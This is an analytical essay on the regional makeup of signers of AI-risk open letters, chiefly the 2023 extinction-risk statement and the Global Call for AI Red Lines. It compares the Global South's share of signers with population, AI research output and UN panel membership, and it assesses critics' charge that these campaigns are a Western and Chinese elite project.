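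Any effect of translation is hard to find in the lists. Portuguese and Spanish versions may have helped in Latin America, which has more signers than any other part of the Global South. But Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, where Swahili is widely spoken, have only one signer each, while Nigeria has seven. The German and Japanese versions are a better test because the same person translated both. Germany has about 30 people on the open list, while Japan, South Korea, Israel and Russia have seven in total.

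I suspect a translation does little unless someone also sends it to people. It probably matters least to professors and ministry officials who already work in English. It could matter more to local journalists or community groups, but a campaign that selects signers for their standing or achievement is less likely to seek them out.

### Which intermediaries brought in the Global South?

Several organisations could have passed the call on to people in the Global South, but the organisers do not thank any of those in the table for recruiting signers.

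| Possible intermediary | Connection with the lists | Evidence of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm Initiative, Lagos | Signed as an organisation; its director and a colleague also signed | None published, but plausible for Nigeria |
| AI Safety Asia | Two leaders signed early; the organisation isn't listed | None published |
| Globethics, Geneva | Signed as an organisation; employs a Peruvian signer | None published |
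| UNESCO networks | Two early Latin American signers list UNESCO roles | None published; a group on red lines became active later |
| The Elders | Juan Manuel Santos and Mary Robinson signed; the organisation isn't listed | None published |
| AI Safety Türkiye (borderline group) | Signed as an organisation; 15 people in Türkiye are on the open list | Publicised the call |

**Paradigm Initiative** is the strongest candidate. Three of Nigeria's four signatory organisations are in the early, nearly alphabetical block: Paradigm Initiative, the Centre for Information Technology and Development, and Tech Hive Advisory. They work on related subjects and could easily have heard from one another, but Iliadis and Tatevossian might instead have written to each separately. Nigeria's two education officials form a second early cluster, which suggests that digital-rights groups weren't the only route.

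**The Elders** probably account for at most one signer from the Global South. Santos and Robinson both belong to the group, so one may have recruited the other, or the same person may have approached both. The organisers may also have found them while looking for former heads of state. Globethics seems to matter even less, since its only known link to the Global South is its employee Paola Galvez Callirgos.

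**AI Safety Asia** is harder to judge. Its leaders signed early, but the other early signers in Asia outside China are spread across several countries, with no obvious cluster around the organisation.

The organisers might have found Francisco Sagasti of Peru or the Mexican lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Alvarez through UNESCO. UNESCO's network of civil-society and academic groups made AI red lines the theme of one of its subgroups, but the organisers list this among the developments since the launch, so the subgroup can't explain how the first signers were recruited.

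Some signers may also have been recruited through press freedom and media development groups. Ressa and the head of Reporters Without Borders are on the home page. Three of the early signatory organisations from the Global South work on journalism, radio or media research: Fundación Gabo in Colombia, the Bangladesh radio network and the Center for Media Research in Nepal. The head of Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria signed too. Contacts between such groups could explain how a campaign run from Paris reached Kathmandu and Dhaka. This is also an inference from a cluster of signers, and a civil-society mailing list would explain the cluster just as well.

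Even a public endorsement, such as AI Safety Türkiye's, is little evidence of how signers were recruited. In its blog post, the group lists famous supporters and tells readers that they have a right to demand AI that benefits them, but never asks them to sign. The signers in Türkiye could equally have heard about the call from a colleague, or from news that the Istanbul-born Daron Acemoğlu had signed.

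*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, ends with directions to the campaign's website for anyone interested in joining the call. CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil-society organisations, interviewed Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps non-profits use AI, about the campaign. Neither CIVICUS nor AI4NGO is among the signatory organisations. The interview may have reached readers in the Global South, but it included no invitation to sign.

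One extra question on the sign-up form, asking how people heard about the call, would have settled most of this.

### Did the workshops add signers?

After the launch, the organisers turned from collecting names to diplomacy. They report contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* home page lists the events:

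| Event | Place | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering around the UN General Assembly, October 2025 | New York | The West |
| Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law | London | The West |
| Workshop at the AAAI conference, a large AI research meeting | Singapore | Borderline |
| Meeting during the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Delhi | Global South |
| Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, at UNESCO | Paris | The West |
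| Conference at Sciences Po with the G7 label | Paris | The West |

The organisers name seven countries that had representatives at the workshops: Brazil and India, which are in the Global South, and the UK, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. Representatives of the EU and UNESCO also took part. The organisers name no African country. Some of the twenty-odd countries whose diplomats they spoke to may well be African, but the website doesn't list them.

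The organisers don't claim that any of these participants signed. Government representatives may not be free to sign an appeal addressed to governments, so a workshop could have been useful even if it added no signers.

The list of organisations gives a rough test of whether the workshops recruited signers. All three Indian organisations and the only identifiable Brazilian one are in the early alphabetical block, and none has clearly joined from either country since. Three of the 37 later organisations are from the Global South, one each from Thailand, Nigeria and Vietnam, and none of those countries hosted a workshop. The Delhi meeting therefore doesn't seem to have brought in any Indian organisations by 30 July 2026, though it could have brought in a few individuals, whose entries are undated. Singapore might be an exception, as the local technology firm Affinidi is among the later names,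 but Affinidi could have signed before the workshop.

I think the organisers conclude too much from the workshops. They say that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every event, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and children's safety. But the same campaign convened the workshops, and its published examples of red lines cover much the same areas. People who attend such workshops have often read those examples. Agreement between participants in London and Delhi is still encouraging, but it would be better evidence of a worldwide consensus if local groups had run the meetings and chosen the agenda.

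### What happened around and after July 2026

The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at the Indian summit in February 2026. The July version of their website mentions the workshop in Delhi but no such endorsement. Their next opportunity was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. They wanted it to produce an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines.

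That UN process was far larger than the campaign. It drew about 2,200 people from more than 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with human rights in the technology industry. Its co-chairs were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, the latter a Global South country. Attending the dialogue did not mean endorsing the campaign's text, so attendance does not count as a signature on the Global Call.

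The follow-up appeal of 24 September 2026 gave no account of new signers from the Global South.

The organisers plan to seek an agreement partly through rich countries. They suggest that a "coalition of the willing", perhaps starting with countries already in the G7's Hiroshima AI process, could take red lines to the G7, the G20 and BRICS. They also point to France's G7 presidency in 2026. The G20 and BRICS include Brazil, India and South Africa, so large developing countries would have a part in the talks. Smaller ones would probably have to wait for a General Assembly resolution. The organisers list such a resolution and a joint ministerial statement by willing states as the two possible steps by the end of 2026.

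### What the organisers say about who is missing

Organisers mostly describe the breadth of their support in terms of professions. In its newsletter, CAIS called its 2023 signers a "broad, diverse coalition" and then listed academic disciplines. The Global Call's launch release described an unprecedented range of signers, from AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. Both descriptions are fair, but signers from different fields can still work in the same country, as an economist at MIT and a physicist at Princeton do.

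Segerie wrote under the launch post that the aim was to build "the broadest and most influential coalition possible". Breadth and influence can conflict. A campaign with limited staff gets more press from a Nobel laureate in New York than from five lecturers in Dhaka, and governments may listen to the laureate more. The organisers could reasonably have put influence first, although they have not said they did.

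In these accounts, neither set of organisers acknowledges a shortage of signers from the Global South or names funding, travel or language as a barrier. The translations suggest that the Global Call's team had considered language. Travel can't have stopped anyone from filling in a web form, but it affects who meets the organisers in person. Someone from Nairobi would have needed an international flight to attend any of the six workshops.

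People outside the campaigns have been more direct about the problem. In CIVICUS's interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Wang said AI4NGO works on "amplifying excluded voices" so that they have meaningful representation in policy debates. In its account of the Geneva process, the Global Network Initiative acknowledges that the process had yet to reach some voices, even with over 100 countries taking part.

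## Under-represented compared with what?

Anyone who says that the Global South is missing from these lists needs some idea of how many signers it should have had. A share of 3.8% would be astonishingly high for Iceland and very low for India. The representation ratio makes the comparison explicit:

$$\text{representation ratio} = \frac{\text{a region's share of the signers}}{\text{its share of the comparison group}}$$

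The ratio divides a region's share of signers by its share of a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means the region has half the signers its share of the comparison group would suggest. Counted by affiliation, the Global South has 26 of the 689 signers of the extinction-risk statement (3.8%) and 51 of the 744 people on the Global Call (6.9%). The choice of comparison group depends on whether the signers speak for the world's people, for AI experts or for countries.

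### Signers as representatives of people

The world has about 8.2 billion people. In round figures, just under 5.3 billion of them (64%) live in the Global South as counted here, 1.4 billion (17%) in China and 1.0 billion (12%) in the West. The ratios for the Global South are therefore

$$\frac{3.8\%}{64\%} \approx 0.06 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6.9\%}{64\%} \approx 0.11$$

for the extinction-risk statement and the Global Call. The West's ratios are about 7 and 6. Put another way, the 2023 statement has one signer for every 1.6 million people in the West and one for every 200 million in the Global South. China does about as badly as the Global South on this measure, with ratios of 0.08 and 0.10.

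Uncertainty about individual signers hardly matters here. If every doubtful name on the Global Call belonged to the Global South, the ratio would still be only 0.24. For the Global South's share of signers to match its share of the world's population, the campaign would need about 1,180 more signers, all from the Global South.

Population is a demanding standard for a list of scientists and former presidents, because it assumes that a person in rural Bihar and a professor in Zurich have an equal claim to be on it. That assumption makes sense if the list is evidence of what humanity wants. It makes much less sense if the signers' authority comes from knowing how AI systems work, since people with that knowledge are spread very unevenly across countries.

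### Signers as experts

The best recent data on where leading AI researchers work come from conference papers. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025) sorted authors at three top machine-learning conferences by the income group of the country where they work. They found that low- and middle-income countries were clearly under-represented and the imbalance had grown in recent years.

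Their figures for the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, appear to break down like this:

| Income group of the authors' countries | Papers | Share of papers with a known country |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2,951 | 69.5% |
| Upper-middle (includes China) | 1,249 | 29.4% |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 1.0% |
| Low | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Unknown | 1,043 | |

The two lowest groups, which include India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, account for 1.0% of the papers. Eleven signers of the extinction-risk statement (1.6%) and 28 signers of the Global Call (3.8%) work in countries in these groups. Those shares are about 1.5 and 3.6 times the groups' share of papers, so by this measure poorer countries are over-represented on both lists.

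Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are in the upper-middle group with China, so a figure for the whole Global South requires guessing China's share of that group. If Chinese institutions account for 90% of the group's papers, the Global South has about 4% of the total, and the ratios are 0.95 and 1.7. China's share is probably higher, which would raise both ratios. The unknown fifth of the papers could lower them if it has unusually many authors from poorer countries.

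These ratios make the lists look somewhat more representative than they are, because many signers aren't AI researchers, and most of the Global Call's signers from the Global South aren't academics at all. A ratio of 1 may also be too low a standard. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that the cost of computing power keeps researchers in poorer countries from taking part in AI development. If they are right, a list with a ratio of 1 reproduces an existing exclusion.

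**Comparing signers with publication counts gives a different result.** Top conferences accept only a small part of the world's AI research. The Middle East and North Africa produced 4.27% of AI publications in 2024, according to iAfrica's report on Stanford University's AI Index. The only signers of the extinction-risk statement who clearly worked in that region were three people in Israel. They made up 0.4% of the list, so the ratio of the region's share of signers to its share of publications was 0.1. Researchers in Cairo or Tehran could reasonably feel overlooked, even though the list looks proportionate when compared with NeurIPS.

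The sources disagree even on the share of publications from China, the biggest producer. iAfrica gave it as 17.8%, while The Next Web (2026), reporting on the same index, gave 23.2%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses other data and gives a provisional figure of nearly 36% for 2025. With these shares, China's ratio on the extinction-risk statement is 0.07, 0.06 or 0.04 respectively. China looks under-represented in all three cases, but data this inconsistent can't be used to settle whether a ratio is 0.8 or 1.2.

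Comparing countries with the United States avoids the need for a world total. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts researchers who have published on bias in AI, finding 1,145 in the US, 241 in China, 183 in the UK, 148 in Germany, 64 in India and 52 in Italy. The next table compares these counts with those for signers of the extinction-risk statement.

| Country | Authors per 100 US authors | Signers per 100 US signers | Signers' figure divided by authors' |
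|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16.0 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Italy | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 12.9 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| India | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| China | 21.0 | 2.6 | 0.12 |

Germany and Italy are under-represented too, so the 2023 statement seems to have had weak reach outside the English-speaking world, and the weakest in India and China. Britain's figure is high mostly because of Google DeepMind, and without the 63 signers who work there, it would be about 1.2. These numbers are a rough check at best, because bias research is only one part of the field and people who work on it may be less drawn to a warning about extinction.

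On the Global Call, India comes closer to its standing in bias research. It has six signers, and the United States has at least about 170. That is at most 3.5 Indian signers per 100 US signers, or about six-tenths of the equivalent ratio in bias research.

These data all record where researchers work, as the affiliation counts do, so the comparison is fair. But it can't show whether people originally from the Global South are missing.

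Migration also affects the baseline. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number moving there had dropped 89% since 2017. If more Indian and Brazilian researchers stay at home, the Global South's share of researchers will rise even if nobody's views on AI risk change. The ratio would then fall if an organiser kept recruiting through the same American departments.

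The ratio becomes useless if expertise is defined too narrowly. Stanford HAI's chart of where notable AI models came from in 2025 lists the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. If only the makers of such models count as experts, the Global South's expected share is close to zero, and a single signer from Accra would make the region over-represented.

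### Signers as delegates

Some international bodies on AI choose their members partly by country. They are the natural comparison for anyone who thinks the signers of a call for global rules should represent countries in similar proportions to the bodies that might help make those rules.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires geographical balance and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and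 the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, synthesizes research on advanced AI and grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of its expert advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 29 nominating countries for the second edition. The United States isn't among them, though it was still listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025.

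| Group | UN panel, by nationality | Safety report's advisory panel, by nominating country |
|---|---|---|
| Global South | 16 (40%) | 9 (31%) |
| The West | 15 (37.5%) | 12 (41%) |
| China | 2 (5%) | 1 (3%) |
| Borderline group | 3 (7.5%) | 4 (14%) |
| Japan, South Korea, Israel, Russia | 4 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

The UN panel's 40% is based on members' origins, so it isn't comparable with the counts for the full lists of signers, which are based on affiliation. The UN's *Panel Members* includes short biographies that can be used to count panel members by affiliation too. Six of the 16 members from the Global South clearly work there, in Kenya, Chile, Brazil, South Africa, Uganda and India. Another six work for Western institutions. Five of them are at universities in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan is at PATH, a health non-profit based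 in Seattle. The remaining four are hard to classify, including Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, because she has a post at Columbia.

The Global South's share of the UN panel is between 15% and 25% by affiliation. Eight of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, though only two are American nationals. The UN's limit on nationality prevents any country from filling the panel with its citizens, but it doesn't stop the panel from drawing heavily on the same universities as the open letters.

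Compared with that 15% to 25%, the extinction-risk statement's ratio is 0.15 to 0.25 and the Global Call's is 0.27 to 0.46. Signers on the Global Call's home page can be counted by origin, so the fair comparison there is seven of 65 people against 16 of 40, a ratio of 0.27.

Neither campaign had rules like the UN's. Under a limit of two signers per nationality, nearly all of the 348 signers at American institutions would have had to be nationals of other countries or be left off the list. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that such a rule could exclude world-class talent. Turning away a third Canadian laureate would also make an open letter look absurd, and it would probably get less attention.

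The safety report is a useful test of what the rules achieve because only part of its team consists of nominees. Two of its 24 senior advisers, whom Bengio and colleagues describe as leading international researchers, work in the Global South (Teresa Ludermir in Brazil and Alvaro Soto in Chile). That is 8%, slightly above the Global Call's 6.9%. None of the 33 writers, excluding Bengio, lists an institution in the Global South, and one works for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation.

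In the same report, people from the Global South make up 31% of the advisory panel, whose members governments nominated, 8% of the senior advisers and none of the writers. This suggests that the campaigns' low shares are fairly normal for international work on AI safety when nobody is obliged to ensure regional balance. It also suggests that counting only the advisory panel would overstate the Global South's influence on the report, since the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the text.

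### Which governments were in the room before

The campaigns arrived in a field where most developing countries had little part in the existing agreements. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisers looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the G20's, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven:

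- 48 of 54 in Africa
- 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific
- 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean
- 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe
- 0 of 29 in the UN's group of Western European and other states

The choice of initiatives affects the result. The sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have been party to every initiative. It leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all of which had very wide support. Including them would have sharply reduced the figure of 118. But the figure is a fair measure of who took part in the smaller agreements, where a few governments can do more to set the terms.

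Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* makes a different objection, that it was natural for G7 members to take the lead because AI has advanced the most in their countries. That is a good argument about rules for AI developers, most of whom are in a few countries, but it is weaker for the Global Call, whose organisers want every government to accept the same prohibitions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still gave the figure as 118, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put the number of countries without a meaningful voice at over 100. The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 probably widened participation. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and international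 organisations had joined the summit's declaration by 24 February, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala among the latest. Even if all 91 were UN member states, 102 member states hadn't joined.

Another baseline is the share of UN member states, counting each state equally, as in a General Assembly vote. About 130 of the 193 belong to the Global South as defined here.

### One list, many ratios

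The table gives the Global South's ratio for each comparison group. It counts signers by affiliation, except in the nationality row, which uses the origin counts for the two featured lists.

| Comparison group | Global South's share of the group | Extinction-risk statement | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 64% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| UN member states, counted equally | 67% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
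| UN panel, by nationality | 40% | 0 to 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Safety report's advisory panel | 31% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| UN panel, by workplace | 15–25% | 0.15–0.25 | 0.27–0.46 |
| Safety report's senior advisers | 8% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers, if China has 90% of its income group | 4% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers, lower-middle and low income only | 1.0% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Safety report's writers | 0% | Undefined | Undefined |

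Representation among signers of the extinction-risk statement is almost exactly proportionate when compared with one group, but about 17 times lower than proportionate when compared with another. A defender and a critic can both be correct if they use different comparison groups, so the argument should be about which group fits the claim.

The conference rows are the right comparison for the claim that "experts agree", and the Global South's share of the 2023 statement's signers fits them fairly well. The fit is no worse if the count includes only academics whom the Center for AI Safety labelled as AI scientists. Eight of them worked in the Global South and 138 in the West, so the Global South had 5.5% of the combined total. The main gap is China. If Chinese institutions have 90% of the upper-middle group's papers, they produced about 26% of the NeurIPS papers with a known country but supplied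 1.3% of the signers, a ratio of 0.05. Even a proportionate list of volunteers wouldn't show that most experts agree.

To support a claim that "the world agrees", the only sensible comparison is with world population, and both lists fall far short. The UN panel would also fall short. Despite an open call, thousands of applicants and a rule requiring balance, 40% of its members are from the Global South by nationality, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. A few hundred prominent people are the wrong sample for measuring world opinion, and surveys of the public would measure it much better.

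The claim that governments should listen is harder to assess, because a warning can deserve attention wherever it comes from. The risk would be just as large if every signer of the 2023 extinction-risk statement had lived in San Francisco. The statement asks governments for little beyond attention, so the delegate rows are only a weak objection to it.

They are a bigger problem for the Global Call, which asks states to negotiate, accept and enforce prohibitions. Its ratios on those rows run from 0.10 to 0.46. To match the safety report's advisory panel, it would need about 260 more signers from the Global South, five times as many as it has now. Its current signers there come from 23 of about 130 countries, even counting Santos, Ressa and Sagasti by origin, so diplomats from the other hundred or so would find no compatriot working at home among the 744 signers.

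## Do the counts support the charge of a Western and Chinese elite project?

The counts support the charge only in part. Nine in ten signers of the 2023 extinction-risk statement came from the West and very few from China, so "Western" describes it better than "Western and Chinese". Only the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) fit the label "Western and Chinese". Most signers are elites in some sense, including those from the Global South. The weakest part of the charge is the claim that people in the Global South don't share the worry, though the polls that asked about extinction itself were mostly in richer countries.

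### Who makes the charge?

Nobody seems to have made the charge in exactly those words. Critics in Africa, Asia and Latin America usually blame the West or the Global North, and they mostly mean AI governance in general, not who signed an open letter.

The closest match to the charge is in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers, most of them at African institutions. They write that American and Chinese companies mediate much of Africa's engagement with AI, and call the result "something of a digital land grab". They point to Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on data centres in Africa and a $1 billion Microsoft programme in Kenya.

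That complaint is about who owns the infrastructure. Rachel Adams, who co-wrote it, also appears on the Global Call's home page, so she either didn't think the complaint applied to the call or thought the call was worth signing anyway.

Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa heard a similar complaint at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo (2026) reports in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies were writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. In Orembo's account, neither speaker named China.

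Other critics blame the North alone. Singh and Vale's essay *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, which predates both main statements, called the research agenda on existential risk largely "North led". Png (2022) wrote that Western European and North American governments and industry lead the dominant discussion of AI. EUIdeas' *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (2024) blamed Western academics, whose funding and networks let them set research priorities for everyone else.

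The word "elite" is rarer. Wiaterek, in *New Global Governance Window*, warns of injustice from "elite AI regulation", and *Artificial intelligence colonialism* describes wealth flowing to a global elite, mainly in the North. The Decoder used "AI elite" in its headline about the 2023 statement, but only to mean leading researchers and executives. Mindplex's satire *The West is Afraid of Robots* (2025), by an Ethiopian author, makes a version of the charge through a fictional physicist in Addis Ababa who calls existential dread a luxury item.

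Counting by affiliation would also misplace some of the critics. Singh was a doctoral student in Edinburgh and Vale in Leiden, so both would count as Western. Some of the criticism also comes from outside the South. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Americans Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the companies already concentrating economic power.

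The charge combines four claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. The signers are nearly all Western or Chinese.
2. They are an elite of office, wealth or fame.
3. Western organisers chose the agenda.
4. People in the Global South don't share the concern.

### Are nearly all the signers Western or Chinese?

The counts support the charge for the extinction-risk statement, where 92% of signers are Western or Chinese by affiliation, though China contributes only 1.3 percentage points of that. On the Global Call, the two groups make up 79% of signers, or about 87% if everyone without a known country works in the West or China. They are clearly most of that list, but "nearly all" is too strong.

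The Global South has more signers than China on both lists, by about three to one in 2023 and four to one on the Global Call. The counts therefore give more reason to name the Global South than China as the second group in the label "Western and Chinese."

The mistake is understandable, because Chinese names are much easier to see at the top of the 2023 page. Press coverage had the same emphasis, with The Decoder describing the signers as company heads and leading scientists "in the U.S. and China".

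A Chinese project would also need Chinese organisers, and neither main statement had any. IDAIS did have Chinese organisers, and nearly all its signers worked in the West or China, so the label is accurate for IDAIS.

### Are they an elite, and does it matter?

Most of the signers are elite, as the organisers of both statements intended, though the label fits the Global Call's open list less well. Lists like these will contain prominent people from whatever region they draw on.

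Wealth is a greater concern with the 2023 list, because the AI company executives who signed it had a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. The Global Call's signers from the Global South mostly have professional standing or hold public office instead.

Many people are still missing from the lists of signers. In a submission to the UN's AI dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI says discussions of AI governance tend to leave out groups including indigenous communities, grassroots organisations, data labellers and content moderators. A few signers run small local groups, but no signers seem to be workers who label data or moderate content for AI companies.

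The Observatory has a similar problem, because anyone with time to comment on a draft about AI governance is probably part of an elite, wherever they live. The people it consulted include academics in Pretoria and Cape Town, an official from Uganda's data protection office and a Meta employee.

None of this makes the Global South's signers worse representatives than the Western ones. Juan Manuel Santos no longer holds office and has no mandate to speak for Colombians about AI, but Geoffrey Hinton has no mandate to speak for Canadians either.

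Elite status matters more when a country's elite and its public want different things. Segun and colleagues recount that police in Uganda said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists there feared the cameras would be used for repression. A Ugandan security official and a Ugandan activist would each count as one signer from the Global South, though they might want opposite red lines.

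The less famous signers may be more useful for this purpose. Orembo argues that civil-society groups often encounter the harms of AI long before anyone formally reports them, because they work directly with the people affected. The head of a digital-rights group in Lagos may therefore know more about those harms than a former president does. That knowledge is a better reason than nationality alone to count such a signer as a representative.

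### Did Western organisers choose the agenda?

The charge is hard to dispute for the 2023 statement. People at American and British institutions wrote one sentence about one risk, and signers could accept or decline it but not change it.

The Global Call's organisers also wrote the text before most signers saw it, and they credit no organisation based in the Global South with advice on it. They continued to lead the effort afterwards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) traces the agenda of a London roundtable with more than 140 participants to months of research, advocacy and coalition-building led by The Future Society.

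Western organisers may still have picked subjects that matter in the Global South. The table compares the priorities of Southern critics with the text and example red lines of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

| Priority | Who raises it | Place in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Segun and colleagues | Example red line on mass surveillance and social scoring |
| Manipulation of elections | Segun and colleagues | Example red line on large-scale persuasion |
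| Autonomous weapons | Singh and Vale | Example red line |
| Job losses | Singh and Vale | "Mass unemployment" is in the text, with no red line |
| Fair wages and child labour in mining | African Observatory on Responsible AI | None |
| Access to computing power | African Observatory on Responsible AI | None |
| Environmental damage | Singh and Vale | None |
| Failures in local languages | Orembo | None |
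| Automated decisions without appeal | Orembo | None, apart from a general mention of human rights |

The proposed red lines overlap with concerns about harm to the South more than the charge suggests. Singh and Vale give autonomous weapons as their first example of a danger that Northern countries develop and Southern populations suffer, citing a UN panel's finding that such weapons had pursued retreating forces in Libya. The Global Call's organisers include a ban on using such weapons without meaningful human control among their examples of red lines.

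The gaps are serious too. Orembo notes that the UN's scientific panel on AI found machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Errors like that could kill someone without any loss of control over an advanced system. Identity systems designed for Western naming customs may reject the single names that many Tuareg use, according to *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Access to chips is another grievance. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) points out that African countries have many of the minerals used in chips but little power to bargain for the chips themselves.

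Part of the explanation is that a red line is a prohibition, whereas governments would have to provide the fund that the Observatory wants for building data centres in poor countries. But this doesn't explain everything in the table. A campaign could propose a ban on child labour in AI supply chains, or on welfare systems that cut people off without a right of appeal.

**Groups in the Global South have also asked for red lines.** The African Observatory on Responsible AI wants clear commitments to red lines grounded in human rights, ideally through a global convention, though it prefers flexible frameworks to detailed rules in most other areas. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* reports that the alliance has asked the UN to agree on definitions of red lines. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, from the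 Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, lists the lack of a binding treaty or mandatory enforcement among the problems.

These requests aren't wholly independent of the Global Call. The Observatory published its submission on the website of the Global Center on AI Governance, which Adams founded, and the UN dialogue took place ten months after the campaign's launch. Still, the Southern groups describe red lines as a way to protect rights and put less emphasis on catastrophe. They might well accept the Global Call's form but list different red lines.

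**Few signers from the Global South have explained publicly why they signed.** Maria Ressa is the only one with a statement on the campaign's home page. She warns of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation", and calls cooperation the only rational way to pursue national interests. Western safety researchers often discuss engineered pandemics, and journalists and rights groups know the other two risks well.

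Adams's reasons for signing have to be inferred from her other work. She and her co-authors wrote that frontier AI poses universal risks, though their impact will be unequal, and that leaving out African perspectives could produce rules that don't fit the continent's problems. Her centre held a webinar on the subject 13 days before the Global Call's launch. Scott Timcke, one of the co-authors, said there that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Adams may have signed to join a discussion that had excluded people like her.

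A third case connects the critics and the signers. Singh and Vale's claims about autonomous weapons rely heavily on a 2019 paper in which E. Garcia calls military AI a wake-up call for the Global South. Garcia appears to be Eugenio Vargas Garcia, the Brazilian diplomat who later signed both main statements. If so, he saw no contradiction between the critics' worry about present weapons and a warning about extinction.

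### Is the concern foreign to the Global South?

Surveys suggest that it isn't, at least if the question is whether AI is a serious threat. The surveys differ a lot in wording and quality.

The Elders' *Existential threats* has the most relevant poll, which covers four large countries in the Global South and the United States. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a wider poll by the British firm Public First. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) probably has the strongest method, with national samples and face-to-face interviews in all eight of its Global South countries. New Space Economy summarises some of Pew's results. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports figures from the research firm Forrester.

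A poll of American voters described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and a UK government survey also give results for the sentence in the 2023 statement.

| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders | 10,659 people in the US, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, August 2024 | 60% see AI as a significant threat; 65% support more international governance |
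| GZERO Media | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years |
| Pew Research Center | 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the US, plus US samples, early 2025 | More concerned than excited: US 50%, Brazil 48%, India 19%, South Korea 16% |
| Outlook Business | People in Indian cities, Australia and Singapore | See AI as a serious threat to society: India 45%, Australia 36%, Singapore 28% |
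| UK government | Several countries, including Germany and South Korea | 40% to 56% agree with the 2023 sentence |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% agree with the 2023 sentence |

The Elders' summary gives no separate figure for the Global South on AI, but it is possible to work out a minimum. The five countries had samples of about the same size. Even if every American in the poll had called AI a significant threat, the average in the other four would be

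$$\frac{5 \times 60\% - 100\%}{4} = 50\%$$

By the same calculation, at least 56% of people there support more international governance. The real figures are surely higher, because not every American said yes. The Elders commissioned the poll and their chair signed the Global Call, so a pollster with less stake in the result should repeat it. Another 29% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI.

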